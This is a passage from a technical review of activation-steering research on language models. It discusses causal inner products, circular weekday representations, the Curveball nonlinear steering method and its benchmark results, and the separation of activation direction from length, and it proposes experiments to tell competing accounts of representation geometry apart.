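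In Llama models, angles in the residual stream are also somewhat less arbitrary, because each layer divides the activation by its overall size before using it. Stretching one coordinate changes that size by a different factor for each input, and the later weights can't fully compensate. They can compensate for a rotation, but a rotation doesn't change angles. The proof by Park and colleagues that stretching doesn't change predictions applies to activations after the last such division.

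So the angles in Kayan and Zhang's cone aren't arbitrary the way angles between keys are. But their meaning is still unclear, because later layers may respond to some directions far more than to others. Two difference vectors 10 degrees apart could have very different effects if they differ in a direction the model is sensitive to.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing the measure of angle so that independent concepts come out at right angles. They call it the causal inner product. To estimate it, they assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, the new dot product of two word directions a and b is

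aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

A rescaling that stretches word vectors along a direction shrinks activations along it, so the matching formula for two differences between final-layer activations, Δ₁ and Δ₂, is Δ₁ᵀ Σ Δ₂.

A difference Δ changes the score of a token by Δ·γ, so the new cosine between two differences is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes they cause. If the two coordinates of the word vectors are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) cause uncorrelated changes, and the new angle between them is 90 degrees. With standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, the angle is less than 5 degrees. Stretching the activations no longer changes the angle, because the word vectors shrink by the same factor.

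Directions built this way worked as intended in Llama 2. After "Long live the", adding the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word. In another test, adding this direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but not of "King" over "king".

Still, the theory doesn't single out one measure, because it leaves one free parameter for each dimension of the space. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for simplicity. The right angles they found between concepts are weak support for that choice. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where the theory predicts it shouldn't.

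The largest gap is in the middle layers, where the theory doesn't apply but, as Lee and colleagues point out, probing and steering usually work best.

Researchers could apply the same idea at a middle layer by adding each difference vector there, recording how every token's score changes, and correlating those changes between vectors. This would show whether two vectors have similar effects without relying on the angle between them. But it would cover only the next token, which in step-by-step reasoning may be little more than the first word of the answer.

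### One direction with noise, or several dimensions

If difference vectors don't all point the same way, the simplest explanation is that the behaviour has one direction and each context adds an unrelated shift. These shifts may be predictable, as when a question about money changes the activations in a consistent way that has nothing to do with how the model reasons. On this account, averaging over many contexts removes the shifts. The results of Robertson and colleagues fit this account, because the direction in which questions differed most didn't produce the behaviour by itself.

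The concept may instead need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where this is unavoidable. They call a representation reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like separate directions for breeds of dog. A representation is irreducible if no rotation does either.

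They grouped a sparse autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity and examined the part of the activations that each group reproduced. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use these circles to calculate with days and months, for example to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

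If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, a simple rule moves each day to the next: rotate the plane by about 51 degrees. Each step between days also points about 51 degrees away from the step before it, and the seven steps add up to zero. The difference-of-means vector for "one day later" is therefore zero, and k-means with seven clusters would put each step in its own cluster.

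Engels and colleagues agree that such a circle is linear in one sense, since it lies in a two-dimensional subspace. It is a counterexample only to the claim that every concept occupies a single dimension. Under their definition, a bell-shaped cloud is always reducible, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. So if the deviations of the step-by-step difference vectors within a narrow cone form such a cloud, they are not evidence of an irreducible feature, however many dimensions they fill.

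### Steering along curves

A third account is that activations lie near a curved surface, so the right direction depends on the starting point. On the curve y = x², moving from x = 0 to x = 1 is the step (1, 1), while moving from x = 1 to x = 2 is the step (1, 3). Both steps increase x by 1, but their directions differ by about 27 degrees.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) built a steering method on this idea in *Curveball Steering*. The method maps activations into a space that includes products of two or three of their coordinates, and keeps the main directions of variation there. It then adds one fixed vector in that space, maps the result back to an ordinary activation, and restores whatever the mapping left out. A straight step in the new space becomes a curved path through the activations, so the resulting change to an activation depends on its starting point.

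They compared it with difference-of-means steering on two small models, using layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B and layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, the table gives the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For four tones, it gives the increase in the rating out of 100 given by a language model.

| | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball |
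|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. It did better in seven of the eight on behaviours but only three of the eight on tone. The two methods may have changed the activations by different amounts, because a step of length 1 in the new space can correspond to a much longer or shorter step in the activations. Linear steering moved none of Phi's four behaviours by more than 3 points, which suggests a poor choice of layer, direction or strength as much as a curved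 surface.

### Whether the surface is really curved

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few numbers and rebuild them. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, they divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance, and found many ratios well away from 1. They conclude that the activation space isn't linear.

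But they measured the straight-line distance between the compressed versions, and the distance along the surface on the scale of the activations. If an autoencoder shrinks everything fivefold, the ratio is 5 on a flat surface. If it shrinks only one coordinate fivefold, the ratio varies between 1 and 5 even though the surface is still flat. Measuring both distances between the rebuilt activations would fix these problems.

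Their evidence for clusters comes from the corrigibility data in Llama, one of the cases where linear steering worked better. They ran k-means on the activations without the behaviour, then computed a steering vector from each cluster to the matching activations with the behaviour. These vectors pointed well away from the overall difference of means and fell into groups.

This could happen even with a single direction, because of regression to the mean. Suppose the behaviour always adds 1 to the first coordinate. The second coordinate is unrelated to the behaviour and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Its two values in each pair correlate at 0.5. Clustering the activations without the behaviour into two groups puts the centres at 1.6 and −1.6 on the second coordinate. The matching activations with the behaviour average only 0.8 and −0.8 there. Subtracting gives steering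 vectors of (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8), which are 77 degrees apart. To avoid this, researchers could form the clusters with one wording of each question and compute the vectors with another.

Raval and colleagues also recorded the small displacement that Curveball produces at each activation. The distribution of cosines between these displacements and the mean direction had several peaks. But the displacements come from the fitted mapping, so they reflect the method as well as the model. Running the same procedure on simulated activations from a single Gaussian would show how many peaks the method produces on its own.

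Curveball's displacements also varied in length. For power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, they tended to be longer where the two activations in a pair were further apart, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For corrigibility in Llama, the correlation was −0.42. Some of Curveball's gains may therefore come from varying the length of the displacement rather than from following a curve.

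### Separating direction from length

Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison of steering methods helps to separate these effects. They used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. To test whether an activation's length carries the concept, they trained linear probes on the original activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. The probes trained on original and scaled activations did almost equally well, while those trained on lengths alone stayed close to chance.

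This makes it reasonable to compare activations by angle, but it doesn't show that each concept has one direction. Scaling to length 1 removes only one of thousands of degrees of freedom, so a concept spread over a circle or ten clusters could pass the same test. The steering experiments don't test several directions either, because all the methods used the same one.

Length does matter for the quality of the text. To study it, Aparin and Gaintseva replaced an activation of length r with

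β·r·(γs + √(1 − γ²)·v)

where s is the steering direction, v is the direction of the rest of the activation, γ is the chosen cosine with s (not a word vector here), and β scales the length. At a cosine of 0.7 with β = 1, the part of the activation along v has 0.71 times the original length. If the activation began nearly at right angles to s, that part has lost almost 30 per cent of its length. Raising β to 1.2 restores it to 0.86 of the original. Doing so lowered perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8, while changes in β moved the scores for the concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

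A method that follows a curve can change both the angle and the length at every token. So a fair test of the curved account would use linear steering with the same changes in angle and length at each token and vary only the path.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

| Observation | One direction plus noise | Several dimensions | Curved surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with the deviations from the mean | No effect on the behaviour | A few directions change its form | The effect depends on the starting activation |
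| Using another question's difference vector at equal length | Works as well as the question's own | Can produce a different form of the behaviour | Works worse when the starting activations are far apart |
| Replacing one large step with several small ones, updating the direction each time | No benefit | No benefit | Better results |

Real clusters would fit any of these accounts. Under the first, they would reflect irrelevant differences such as topic. Under the others, they could be separate groups within a subspace or separate patches of a surface.

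The last two accounts also overlap, because a circle is a curve within a two-dimensional subspace. They differ on whether the rest of the subspace means anything. A researcher could test this in the plane of the weekdays by moving an activation to the centre of the circle, which is equally far from all seven days. This should remove the information about the day if only position on the circle matters, but if the plane holds two separate quantities that can take any values, the centre should be as meaningful as any other point.

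The first two rows of the table suggest an experiment on step-by-step reasoning. A researcher could train a simple model to predict each question's difference vector from the activation for a paraphrase of that question. On new questions, they could compare steering with the question's own predicted vector, the vector predicted for a different question, and the mean vector, matching the angle and length at each token. If all three worked equally well and produced the same kinds of solution, the deviations from the mean would be irrelevant to the behaviour. If the question's own prediction worked best, moving gradually from one question's prediction to another's would show whether the useful direction changes smoothly or jumps between groups.
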